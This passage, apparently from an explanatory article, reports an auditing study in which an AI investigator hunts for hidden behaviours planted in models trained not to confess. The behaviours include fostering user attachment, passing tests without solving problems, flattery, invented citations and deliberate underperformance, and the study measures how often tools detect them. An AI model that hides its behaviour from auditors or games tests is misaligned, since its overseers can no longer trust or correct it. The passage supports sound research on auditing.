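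They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator could question a model at length before making ten guesses about what it was hiding, and it succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. One model secretly tries to make users attached to it, a planted behaviour that closely resembles that of the chatbot that prolongs conversations. The investigator found this behaviour reliably just by talking to the model, because it showed in ordinary replies.

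Tools for examining the models' internals had mixed results. They raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. The most successful tool needed no access to the internals. A second AI system wrote many opening passages, and the model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0 per cent.

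Even good internal evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model had a hidden habit of writing programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem. A tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features found some connected with competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the habit. Another tool altered the activations to make models more honest, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those false leads. Changing a model's activations can therefore create false evidence as well as better evidence.

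Examining internals could still be useful despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which investigators who could only observe outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Better investigators might also learn more from the same tools. But most of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as flattery or inventing citations, and an investigator who identifies a habit still doesn't know what purpose it serves, if any. The researchers also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually.

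Evaluators should therefore be careful about what they infer from a clean audit. The hardest models to audit had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. The investigator found their hidden behaviour only 22.2 per cent of the time, averaged over all the tools. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is hiding something, and runs an audit that would find it at this rate and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.
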